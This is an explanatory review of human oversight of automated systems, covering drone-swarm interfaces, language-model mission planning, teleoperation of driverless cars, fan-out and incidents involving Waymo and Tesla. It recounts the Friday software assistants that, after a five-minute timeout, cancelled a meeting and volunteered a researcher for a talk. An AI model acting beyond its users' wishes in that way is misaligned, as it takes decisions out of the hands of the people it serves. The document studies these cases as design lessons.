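Being able to change the objective made no significant difference to overall performance. All three groups covered similar areas, found and tracked similar numbers of targets, and destroyed similar numbers of hostile ones. People with the fixed objective could still influence the vehicles by requesting searches, which may partly explain why they performed about as well as the others.

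Those who could tick several goals understood the situation better. When new intelligence arrived, they reclassified unknown targets more accurately than the fixed-objective group. They also answered questions about the mission more accurately than either of the other groups, though one of the two comparisons fell just short of statistical significance. In the changing mission, they replied to two messages faster than the fixed-objective group, a sign of spare attention. They rated their performance and confidence highest, and the extra control didn't measurably increase their workload.

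The group limited to one goal found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when finding targets was the top priority. But they changed the objective about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for the people who could combine goals. Three of the ten also destroyed a hostile target while the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. If the interface had made no difference, the chance of all three being in that group would have been about 3%. This suggests that the interface mattered, but the evidence is only three people in a study that made many comparisons. The rules arrived as chat messages, and the software evidently didn't enforce them, since it let the operators approve the launches.

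Clare and colleagues couldn't tell whether the changing instructions improved performance by guiding people or just by reminding them of their goals. Participants had about 45 minutes of training and could only switch goals on or off. The five goals closely matched the measures used to score participants. A better fixed objective might have worked as well. Even with the most flexible interface, one participant wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things".

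In an earlier study by Forest and colleagues, summarised by Clare and colleagues, six participants planned missions in advance. The plans that scored best on target value and time came from an interface that didn't let people change the weights, yet the participants preferred the interface that gave them the most control. They had also considered risk and distance, and judged for themselves how much risk was acceptable. Their plans scored lower on the official measures but may have been better by the participants' own standards.

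### Goals in ordinary language

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 let operators type or speak instructions, which a language model turns into plans. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, tested one with 40 robots on emergencies at a simulated chemical plant. Mission rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before what, and the software uses them to work out the orders in which tasks may run. A language model breaks each task into steps, and a scheduler assigns the steps to robots. Operators can confirm or edit the plans, choose between alternatives or send robots to explore an area.

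Three experts and 15 non-specialists tried the system. Non-specialists took 48 seconds to plan with it, compared with 101 seconds by hand, and the average quality score for plans rose from 7.9 to 9.0. The experts intervened more often than the non-specialists and ended up with better plans. In a separate test, removing human verification cut planning time from 15 seconds to 2.5, but plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks from about 98 to 57. Human verification therefore seems worth the extra 12.5 seconds, unless a fire is spreading quickly. The workload findings are harder to interpret, because Chen and colleagues report reductions in simulation ranging from 11.5% to 49%, depending on the measure.

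Plain language works well for telling drones something their sensors haven't picked up. In *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025), an operator who receives a weather alert can tell the drones to avoid the north-west quadrant. When operators reviewed the first plan and gave short corrections like this, the system re-planned successfully in 97% of the cases they flagged.

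There is less evidence about people who change a goal under pressure mid-mission. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns one instruction into a mission for up to five drones, but all 255 of its test missions were simulated, without human participants. In *Chat with UAV* (2025), people judged recorded clips instead of commanding the drones. They found the system less attractive for complex tasks because of the language model's delay. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) compared six language models on four kinds of drone mission and concluded that the model needs a dedicated layer of software around it to carry out its instructions reliably.

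### Choosing a path, answering a question and taking the wheel

When an automated car gets stuck, the operator often gives it narrower instructions. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which the car computes many possible paths, groups similar ones and offers the best of each group. The operator picks one, and the car adjusts it to avoid obstacles. The operator needs to understand how the options differ, but doesn't have to steer. The method fails if the car can't perceive the scene well enough to offer a good path.

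With *waypoint guidance*, the operator clicks a series of points and the car plans its own movement along them, deviating where necessary. With *trajectory guidance*, the operator sets both the path and the speed, and the car follows them exactly. In one version, the operator sends a few metres of path at a time, and the car stops at the end of a segment if no new one has arrived, for example because the connection was lost. A badly drawn path can still cause a collision, because the operator has taken over perceiving obstacles from the car.

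In *perception modification*, the operator changes only the car's model of its surroundings. The operator studies the video, outlines a doubtful object and marks the area as free space or an obstacle. If the operator marks it as free, the car continues with its own plan. In *direct control*, the operator uses a steering wheel and pedals and must cope with latency, the delay in the video and the commands. *Shared control* adds software that can overrule the operator to prevent a crash.

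Researchers have rarely tested these methods against each other. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) found one study in which perception modification was less mentally demanding than direct control, and another in which trajectory guidance worked better under delay but took longer. *Human-Aided Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles through Teleoperation and Arbitration Graphs* (2025) favours having the operator work through the car's own planner, partly because this lowers the risk from human error. However, such a system has to fit closely with one particular car's software.

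Sharing control creates problems when the person and the machine have competing plans. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) calls this a tug-of-war and cites the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. In both, an automatic system wrongly calculated that the nose was too high and kept pushing it down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. The designers hadn't equipped the system to detect the conflict. A system that allows overrides therefore needs a clear rule about who prevails and a way to detect that an override is happening.

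### Checks before the machine accepts an instruction

A machine can check whether it can carry out an operator's command. Miller's planner, for example, reports when a target lies beyond an aircraft's fuel range. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, November 2026) sets out rules for spoken commands to drones. The software it describes turns speech into an action, the drone or team that should perform it, any details, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It rejects an action that the drone can't perform in its current state, such as landing when it is already on the ground. If the command could apply to more than one drone, the software asks the operator which one they meant.

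The remaining steps depend on the software's confidence score. If the score is above the higher of two thresholds, the drone acts. If it is between the two, the software asks the operator to confirm the command, and if it is below the lower one, the software asks the operator to repeat it. The software lowers the score by at least 0.1 whenever it corrects a likely mishearing, such as "drone too" for "drone two". Critical commands, such as aborting a mission, need confirmation whatever the score.

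Ameri and colleagues tested the speech processing with synthetic voices in 11 accents. They left the drone's name out of some commands to imitate distracted operators. With the corrections on, the software identified both the action and the drone correctly for 70% of commands in clear audio and 63% in noise. Without them, the figures were 51% and 42%. Errors this frequent make confirmation necessary, but Ameri and colleagues warn that constant prompting would make a system unusable.

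The machine can also check an instruction against constraints that someone has entered in a form it can use. Chen and colleagues' robots had a formal rule that casualties come before major fires, so their planner could exclude any plan that reversed the order. The operators of the MIT planner received the ban on destroying targets as a chat message, so the planner could not exclude plans that broke it.

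A preview lets the operator catch a misunderstanding before the machine acts on it. In the driving system by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, a passenger says something like "I'm feeling dizzy", and a language model chooses new weights. It then describes the change in plain language, in this case as gentler turns and fewer sudden accelerations. The car applies the weights only after the passenger agrees.

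The language model's description is only a prediction, so the car may not drive as described even if the passenger agrees to it. In the simulated "dizzy" run, the car's acceleration averaged 0.25 metres per second squared, slightly more than the 0.22 it averaged after the passenger asked it to drive normally. It also turned the wheel a little faster. These differences are small and could be due to the traffic, but the car should have driven more gently for a dizzy passenger. A preview that simulated the next few seconds and displayed the expected motion would give the passenger a more reliable basis for approval.

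None of these checks can establish whether the operator has the facts right. The machine requests an answer because its own sensors and software can't settle the question, so it can't reliably verify the answer either. In the Austin school bus case, a Waymo car sent a remote worker a question about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past the bus, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The answer was in the right form and the manoeuvre was feasible. A check against the traffic rules wouldn't have helped either, because the rule about stopping applies only if the answer is "Yes". Asking the worker to confirm might catch a slip of the finger, but someone who has misread the picture will probably confirm the mistake.

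A fixed safety term only partly protects against a false statement. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues included a heavy collision penalty that no instruction could change, but the premature report that it was safe to merge still led to a crash.

The machine can, however, treat the answer as evidence and combine it with its own estimate. Suppose that a car's software gives a 90% chance that the vehicle ahead is a school bus with active signals, and that remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a worker answers "No", the chance that it is such a bus is still:

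> (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

That is far too high to justify driving past. If a second worker also answers "No", the figure falls to about 0.4%, but only if the two workers' mistakes are independent. Two people looking at the same blurred video may well make the same mistake, so a clearer picture or another camera angle could help more than a second opinion.

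## When the machine should ask for help and how many machines one person can supervise

A second opinion on the school bus would make a wrong answer less likely, but the car and the traffic behind it would have to wait. A machine that can ask for help needs rules for when to ask, how long to wait and what to do if nobody replies, and its owner needs enough people to answer.

### A time limit that didn't work

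Researchers at the University of Southern California learned how hard it is to write a rule for when a machine should ask for help when they gave each member of their group a software assistant called Friday. It ran on office computers and the handheld organisers of the time, and it could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) reports that Friday's hardest regular decision was whether the user would arrive at a meeting on time. The user was usually the best judge of that, but might not see Friday's question.

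The first version of the Friday assistant learned from users' earlier answers which decisions to make itself and which to hand over to them. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues wasted time in the meeting room because an absent user's Friday was still waiting.

The researchers then added a time limit. If the user didn't respond within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself. This worked better at first, but it led to some dramatic mistakes once the system was running day and night. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

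Five minutes was a reasonable limit for only some questions. Users at their desks took about five minutes on average to reply, while users with only a handheld took about an hour. Users took about two days to say whether they would give a talk. The limit was also the same whether a wrong guess would waste a few minutes of a colleague's time or cancel a meeting with the head of the division.

### Weighing a better answer against a later one

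Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation. For each person or program that could make the decision, the machine estimates how good the decision would be, counting the cost of possible mistakes, and how likely a reply is by each moment. It also needs to know how the cost of waiting grows. The value of getting a decision at time t is then:

> quality of the decision − cost of waiting until t

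The machine averages this value over all the times a reply might come. It does this for whole sequences of steps, such as "ask the user, wait five minutes, then decide" or "ask, postpone the meeting, keep waiting, then decide", and follows the one with the highest average.

Suppose a driverless car has stopped because it can't identify an object in its lane. A human answer would be worth 15 units more than the car's own best guess. Replies arrive at a rate of 0.1 a second, so the average reply takes 10 seconds. Traffic builds up behind the car, and after t seconds the loss from waiting grows by 0.1t units a second.

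If no reply has come yet, waiting one more second brings an average benefit of 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 units. The car should keep waiting until the cost of another second reaches the same figure:

> 0.1 × t = 0.1 × 15, so t = 15 seconds

If no reply has come by this time limit, the machine should act on its own guess or enter a fallback state. There is a 78% chance that a reply will come before then. The table compares this limit with others.

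| Longest wait | Average gain over deciding at once |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5.0 units |
| 15 seconds | 7.2 units |
| 30 seconds | 6.2 units |
| No limit | 5.0 units |

Giving up after five seconds is no better than waiting forever. The best limit also varies widely with the situation. If the operators are busy and replies arrive at a rate of only 0.02 per second, the best limit falls to three seconds, because a reply is too unlikely to justify a longer delay. If the human answer is worth 150 units more than the car's guess, as it might be when children could be getting off a bus, the best limit rises to 150 seconds.

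In some situations the machine shouldn't limit how long it waits for a person to reply. Scerri and colleagues show that if each second of waiting does the same harm and the chance of a reply stays constant, a machine that was right to start waiting should continue indefinitely, because the calculation comes out the same at every moment. A truck parked in a lay-by with no deadline is roughly in this position. Taking the decision back makes sense when each further second does more harm than the last or a reply becomes less likely.

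A machine can also accept a loss to gain time. In the example, the car might pull over to the kerb after 15 seconds, which resets the penalty for waiting to zero. Its expected gain is then 7.2 units, as it was at the start, so pulling over is worthwhile if it loses fewer than 7.2 units by doing so. This works best when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the extra time is wasted if nobody is likely to answer and unnecessary if an answer is about to arrive.

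The Friday software assistant that postponed a meeting almost 50 times was using a series of short delays to gain time. The new version planned the whole sequence in advance, so it could choose one longer postponement instead. The researchers' model also accounts for the fact that a third delay annoys people much more than the first.

The group used the assistants for more than six months, during which the assistants made many thousands of decisions about when to ask. Scerri and colleagues judged these decisions consistently sensible. Users could still add constraints that barred Friday from a particular action or required it to ask first, and some wanted to. Such constraints are useful because the calculation depends on estimates, and a machine that overestimates the quality of its own decisions will stop waiting for the user too soon.

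### Learning from approvals and overrides

A machine can improve its estimate of its own judgment by recording how people respond to it. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a planner that chooses an action and, with it, one of four levels of human involvement:

- A person performs the action.
- The machine proposes the action and waits for approval.
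- The machine acts while a person watches and can override it.
- The machine acts with nobody watching.

Each level requires human effort. The planner adds this effort to the task's other demands, such as travel time, and looks for the plan that reaches the goal with the lowest total. This requires predicting how people will respond, so the planner keeps a record of approvals, refusals and overrides in similar situations.

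A delivery robot might have to ask an operator before it crosses a road. If operators have approved 199 of its last 200 requests at a quiet crossing, asking again there mostly adds delay. At a busy crossing where they refuse one request in five, asking is still useful. The robot should eventually ask only at the busy crossing, even though the manoeuvre is the same at both.

However, the planner isn't allowed to stop asking on its own. It has no data on how people would respond at a higher level of autonomy and can only get it by trying that level, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore require it to get a person's permission before it tries a level it isn't yet allowed to use. They tested the method on simulated delivery and driving tasks and also connected it to a prototype car.

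They describe the machine's true competence as the highest level of autonomy it can handle without human overrides. This definition relies on people noticing mistakes. An operator who approves everything out of habit will teach the machine that it is competent. Nobody is watching at the highest level of autonomy, so the four-level version gets no more feedback there. The robot could keep crossing the road alone after a new junction has made the road busy.

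Rare events are also a problem, because the machine learns from past situations like the present one. A driverless car might have hundreds of approvals for passing a single broken traffic light and none from a city where a third of the lights have gone out. Each junction looks much the same in both cases, but other drivers may behave differently during the wider outage.

### How quickly drivers take over

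People need time to understand a situation before they can deal with it. Researchers have measured this time mostly in drivers who must take control from a partly automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from a warning or the start of a hazard to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

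The studies reported 520 average times for different conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds.

Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average, whereas watching or reading something hands-free added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert drivers with no other task, though few studies had tested this. Drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster with an audible or vibrating warning than with a purely visual one, but this too comes from a handful of studies. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, reports that takeover alerts reduced takeover time by about 65%. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit of 0.58 seconds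 from having a warning at all.

Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time. Larger time budgets added 1.35 seconds to response times within studies, and the slowest average came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Some of the variation in response times therefore reflects how urgent the situation seemed rather than how fast people could have reacted.

The more serious limitation is that takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first action. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds without noticing a motorcycle alongside is recorded as faster than one who checks the mirror first, although the second driver has much better situational awareness. Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews of how much time is enough. In one, less than seven seconds was judged too short for a fully distracted driver, and in the other, ten seconds was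 judged adequate. Both figures are far above the 2.72-second average.

Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Conditions with a higher average takeover time also tended to have a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so a change that adds one second to the average may add several seconds for some drivers.

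Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Most of the others used a simulator, where participants could expect something to happen during the session, and they reacted one second faster on their second takeover. Someone driving their own car may not have taken over for months. I'd treat 2.72 seconds as a measure of how soon a prepared driver touches the controls, and allow considerably more time for the driver to understand the road.

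Zilberstein would require the machine to cope with slow or absent drivers. He calls a system "strong" if it can always remain in a safe state while waiting for a human response, given realistic assumptions about human delays and errors. A car that will crash unless its driver responds within seven seconds does not meet this definition if the driver is asleep, but a car that can stop by itself does, provided that stopping there is safe.

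### Fan-out and its missing waiting time

A remote operator who helps many machines has the same need to understand each scene, and must also divide attention between them. The number of machines that one operator can supervise without performance falling is called *fan-out*. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, set out to measure it for robots. The usual formula compares neglect time, which is how long a machine can work well without attention, with interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to get it working well again:

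> fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly unattended for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 10, because the operator has time to help nine others while it flies alone.

The formula gives a best case. Nehme and Cummings (2007) explain in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* that it assumes the machines ask for help one at a time, the operator responds at once, and the operator always attends to the right machine. If two drones need help in the same minute, one of them has to wait.

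Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

> fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes for its minute of help, the fan-out falls from 10 to 4. Some of the waiting comes from queues, when the operator is busy with another machine. The rest comes from lost situational awareness, when the operator doesn't realise a machine needs help. That delay can last from seconds to minutes. The time the operator spends thinking about a problem already counts as interaction time.

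Cummings and Mitchell estimated the effect with a simulation in which one person supervises four identical drones attacking air defences. The drones fly their routes themselves, and the operator changes plans when something unexpected happens and gives the commands to arm and fire. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost awareness of the situation. Even when the drones were automated enough that the operator only handled exceptions, the number fell by 36%. More automation shortens the queues, but the operator can still overlook a drone in trouble.

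The corrected formula still gives only an upper limit. A drone's waiting time grows as the operator takes on more drones. The formula also doesn't measure whether the mission succeeds. Ten drones that wait a long time for help might find fewer targets than six that get it promptly.

Mixing types of machine complicates supervision further, because switching between different tasks takes extra time and the operator has to decide which machine to help first. In simulations by Nehme and Cummings, the effect of mixing vehicle types depended heavily on how busy the mix kept the operator. Some mixed teams did better than uniform ones because they needed less of the operator's attention.

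Operators can be too busy or not busy enough. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were occupied more than 70% of the time. Awareness can also fade when people have little to do, because they become bored and complacent, which is the vigilance problem Bainbridge described in control rooms. A machine that calls for help reduces the need to watch it, as long as it detects the problem. Slade's taxi drove through a row of cones, so a remote worker waiting for questions might have had no reason to look at it.

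In the simulations that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, one person controlled between one and 12 aircraft, or up to eight ground vehicles. In recent systems one person supervises more machines, but often because the operator's task has changed. In the chemical-plant experiments by Chen and colleagues, people instructed 40 robots as a team rather than individually, so they spent very little time interacting with each one. The original formula isn't much help in such cases because it assumes that each machine needs its own share of the operator's attention.

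Robotaxi companies still rely on remote operators to answer each car's request individually. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help and whether they do so at the same time.

### When thousands of cars ask at once

Suppose all 70 operators are on duty, any of them can help any of the 3,000 cars, and each answer takes 30 seconds. Together they can answer 140 requests a minute. The request rates below are assumptions chosen to show how such a system behaves.

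On an ordinary day, each car requests help once an hour and needs it for 30 seconds. The fleet sends 50 requests a minute, which keeps about 25 operators busy. The fan-out formula gives the same result, with one operator able to look after about 120 cars.

If the requests are independent, more than 40 operators will rarely be busy at once. The operators would be busy only 36% of the time, well below the 70% at which performance suffers. A manager who looked at months of such data might reasonably conclude that 70 operators were more than enough.

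Now suppose that an event across the whole service area makes each car need help after every five minutes of driving. At first, the fleet would send about 600 requests a minute and the operators would answer 140. Nearly half the cars would be standing still within five minutes.

The queue eventually stops growing, because a waiting car sends no new requests. At that point, 140 cars a minute get an answer and drive for another five minutes, so only 700 are moving. The other 2,300 are standing still. Operators are helping 70 of them, and the remaining 2,230 wait about 16 minutes each.

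| | Ordinary day | Widespread disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed requests | One per car every hour | One per car after every five minutes of driving |
| Operators needed to keep up | About 25 | About 270 |
| Cars standing still | About 25 | About 2,300 |
| Wait before an operator answers | Almost none | About 16 minutes |

Requests per car rose about twelvefold, but the wait went from almost nothing to 16 minutes. The change is abrupt because, with 70 operators, the queue starts to build once each car requests help more often than about every 21 minutes. The overload comes from all the cars meeting the same difficulty, so it can't be predicted from random variation on ordinary days.

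The real outcome could be worse because the calculation treats the cars as separate, while a stopped car can block others and cause them to ask for help too. The harm from waiting also grows faster when every street has a stopped car, so a time limit that suits one stuck car may be much too long for a thousand.

Hiring enough people for the worst day would be expensive. Keeping up would take about 270 operators working without rest, or nearly 400 if each were busy no more than 70% of the time. Most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Cutting the time per answer from 30 seconds to 15 would help, but about 1,600 cars would still be stationary, with a wait of more than five minutes.

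A company can do more by reducing the number of questions its machines send to people. If thousands of cars need the same answer, one person can give it to all of them by changing a fact or a constraint for the whole area. A mistake would also reach all of them, so it makes sense to have someone check the answer carefully, which is practical when there is only one question.

### The San Francisco power cut

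On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, as Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They also sent so many confirmation requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood waiting on already crowded streets.

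Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state agency that oversees robotaxi services. Some lights had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and replies slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

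Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Many cars must have stopped more than once, although KQED and the county transportation authority (SFCTA), in its summary of the later city hearing, both describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The count also includes cars held up by ordinary traffic or by other people's erratic driving, so not all the stops were at dark junctions. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and someone retrieved it after the rest.

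At a conference before the commission in January, Waymo said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released it three weeks later.

The queue example suggests why 829 cars could be enough to overload the system. Suppose that all of them had been in the area at once and had requested help after every five minutes of driving, while the other 2,171 cars in the fleet requested it once an hour. With 70 operators working through a single queue, each request would have taken nearly three minutes, including the time to answer it. Cars in other cities would have waited just as long. The rates are again assumptions, but the example shows that a local problem can use up help that the whole fleet depends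 on.

Waymo's cars followed much the same rule as the first version of Friday. Waymo told the commission that its cars wait until a remote worker deals with their request, "which usually happens promptly". This rule is sensible as long as replies come quickly and a stationary car does little harm. On the evening of the power cut, replies became slower just as blocked junctions were becoming more harmful, and a machine should stop waiting when both of these happen.

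It is harder to decide what the cars should have done next. They had crossed thousands of dark junctions successfully, so a car that had waited too long for confirmation could perhaps have treated the junction as a four-way stop. But the cars that asked were presumably less certain, and sending them across after a time limit might have repeated Friday's mistake with higher stakes. Leaving the junction and waiting at the roadside would have been safer where there was room.

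Stopping was a poor fallback for the city. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff couldn't easily report the problem. The city's emergency management director told the hearing in March 2026 that they had made 31 calls to Waymo's line for emergency services. One caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the mayor had to contact Waymo's executives himself.

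Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timeline partly supports this. People at Waymo could have suspended the service earlier, but they decided to do so only nearly an hour after requests surged. Waymo's staff told the hearing that they hadn't paused at once because their protocol was to get riders to their destinations. That objective is reasonable on most days, but by then it conflicted with the city's need for clear streets.

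The software contributed too, because it asked so many questions. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It has since changed several things:

- Staff can mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.
- A sudden increase in requests about dark traffic lights triggers an internal alert, so that staff can respond sooner.
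- The company has revised its procedures for power cuts and its plans for bringing in extra staff.

Marking a region is the most promising of these, since one decision by a person can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. In Basich and colleagues' terms, the company has moved its cars to a higher level of autonomy at dark junctions, with human permission. The alert addresses the hour of delay. Extra staff are harder to assess because, according to KQED, Waymo couldn't tell the hearing how many people it had added for surges. It also wouldn't commit to connecting its software to the city's "avoid the area" notices, which would let emergency services close streets to the cars without phoning anyone.

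A blackout marker doesn't help with other disruptions, such as flooding. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

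## Driverless cars and trucks

Pausing a whole service during a storm is about the broadest decision that people make for driverless cars. Far more often, a remote worker answers a question from a single car. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. Six of them (Waymo, Tesla, Zoox, Motional, May Mobility and Nuro) develop or run driverless cars, and the seventh, Aurora, runs driverless trucks. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote worker to a dispatcher who advises a human truck driver. In their replies, the companies explained fairly well what happens when a vehicle requests help, but not how often it happens.

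### From question to advice

Waymo's remote workers deal with a car only when its software sends a request, rather than watching over particular cars. Waymo told Markey that the software asks for help when a scene is ambiguous, sometimes even if the car could confidently continue alone. The request goes to an available worker who has passed a test for that type of task. The tasks range from simple checks, such as whether the cabin is clean, to suggesting a path around an obstacle.

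The worker then has to understand the scene. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and see what the car plans to do next. A Motional car stops, sends details of the situation and proposes a plan, which the worker can approve or replace. If traffic is blocking a pick-up area, for example, the worker might suggest two lane changes to get past it.

The car keeps looking for a solution while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone responds. When advice arrives, the car checks it against current conditions. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the worker suggested merging again, and the car merged.

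Getting advice from a remote worker takes seconds on average, and latency accounts for little of that time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A cyclist riding at 5 metres per second covers 1.25 metres in 250 milliseconds, and another 25 metres if the worker then studies the picture for five seconds. Advice can therefore be out of date even with no latency, so the car has to check it on arrival.

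In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and, at any time, about 70 remote workers on duty. About half of the workers were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in two cities in the Philippines. A more senior team, based only in the United States, handles collisions, towing and dealings with the police. The fleet has since grown. Waymo's July recall of its freeway-driving software covered 3,871 cars, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. If 70 workers were still on duty, each would cover about 55 cars, up from 43.

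### Remote driving

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its remote workers may drive its cars. Usually they advise the car, as Waymo's do. They can also change its destination, restart its computers or move it a short way forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, a worker may take direct control, but only when the car is stationary or almost stationary. The car's software then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla says it allows this because a remote worker can move a badly placed car immediately, whereas a police officer or technician would have to travel to it.

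Delay matters even at 10 mph. If latency is 150 milliseconds in each direction and the worker takes one second to react, the car will travel almost six metres between the moment something appears in front of it and the moment it starts to brake.

Electrek (2026) describes three crashes in which a person was driving a Tesla remotely. In July 2025 a car in Austin wouldn't move forward, so the employee on board asked for support. The remote driver took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. Tesla's account of that crash, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, confirms that the car had stopped before the remote driver took over. No one reported an injury. The third crash was in Houston.

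The speed limit probably made the first two crashes milder, but it didn't prevent them. Neither the fence nor the barricade was moving, so slow reactions to other traffic can't explain the crashes. Shared control, in which the car's software can overrule the remote driver, might have prevented both.

Waymo has a limited tool for moving a car that has stopped on a fast road, in the lane beside the shoulder. A specially trained worker can prompt the car to leave the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo doesn't consider this remote driving, but it comes close because a person decides to move the car when its own software hasn't.

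Remote workers at the other five companies cannot drive the vehicles. If their advice doesn't solve a problem, a Motional car stays where it stopped, and the company may send someone to it. This avoids crashes like Tesla's, but the car may block the road for longer.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a remote worker's answer made a Waymo car less safe than it would have been without help. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Shortly before 8 a.m., the empty car approached a school bus picking up children on the other side of an undivided road in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.

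Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth car went by, a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but there was no crash. The NTSB hadn't determined a probable cause when it published this account in March 2026, and it didn't explain why the worker got the answer wrong.

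The car was already correctly stopped when it asked. Waiting would have delayed it by perhaps a minute, while leaving put children at risk. A safer rule would keep the car stationary on a "Yes" alone, but let it leave on a "No" only if its own sensors also indicated that the signals were off. The car would sometimes wait behind a bus unnecessarily, but that delay seems minor.

Waymo's cars had also been passing school buses because of a software fault, which Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars try not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were in its way and drove on.

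A simple example shows how this can happen without anyone changing the weights. Suppose the planner assigns a cost of 10 to passing the bus and 20 to blocking it:

> 30% chance of blocking the bus: staying costs 0.3 × 20 = 6, so the car stays
>
> 70% chance of blocking the bus: staying costs 0.7 × 20 = 14, so the car passes

The numbers are invented and Waymo's software is surely more complicated, but Waymo reported a similar cause. Its cars were already meant to avoid blocking buses before August, and that hadn't caused this problem. The weights were safe only as long as the predictions stayed roughly the same. A constraint against passing a stopped school bus would have applied whatever the software predicted.

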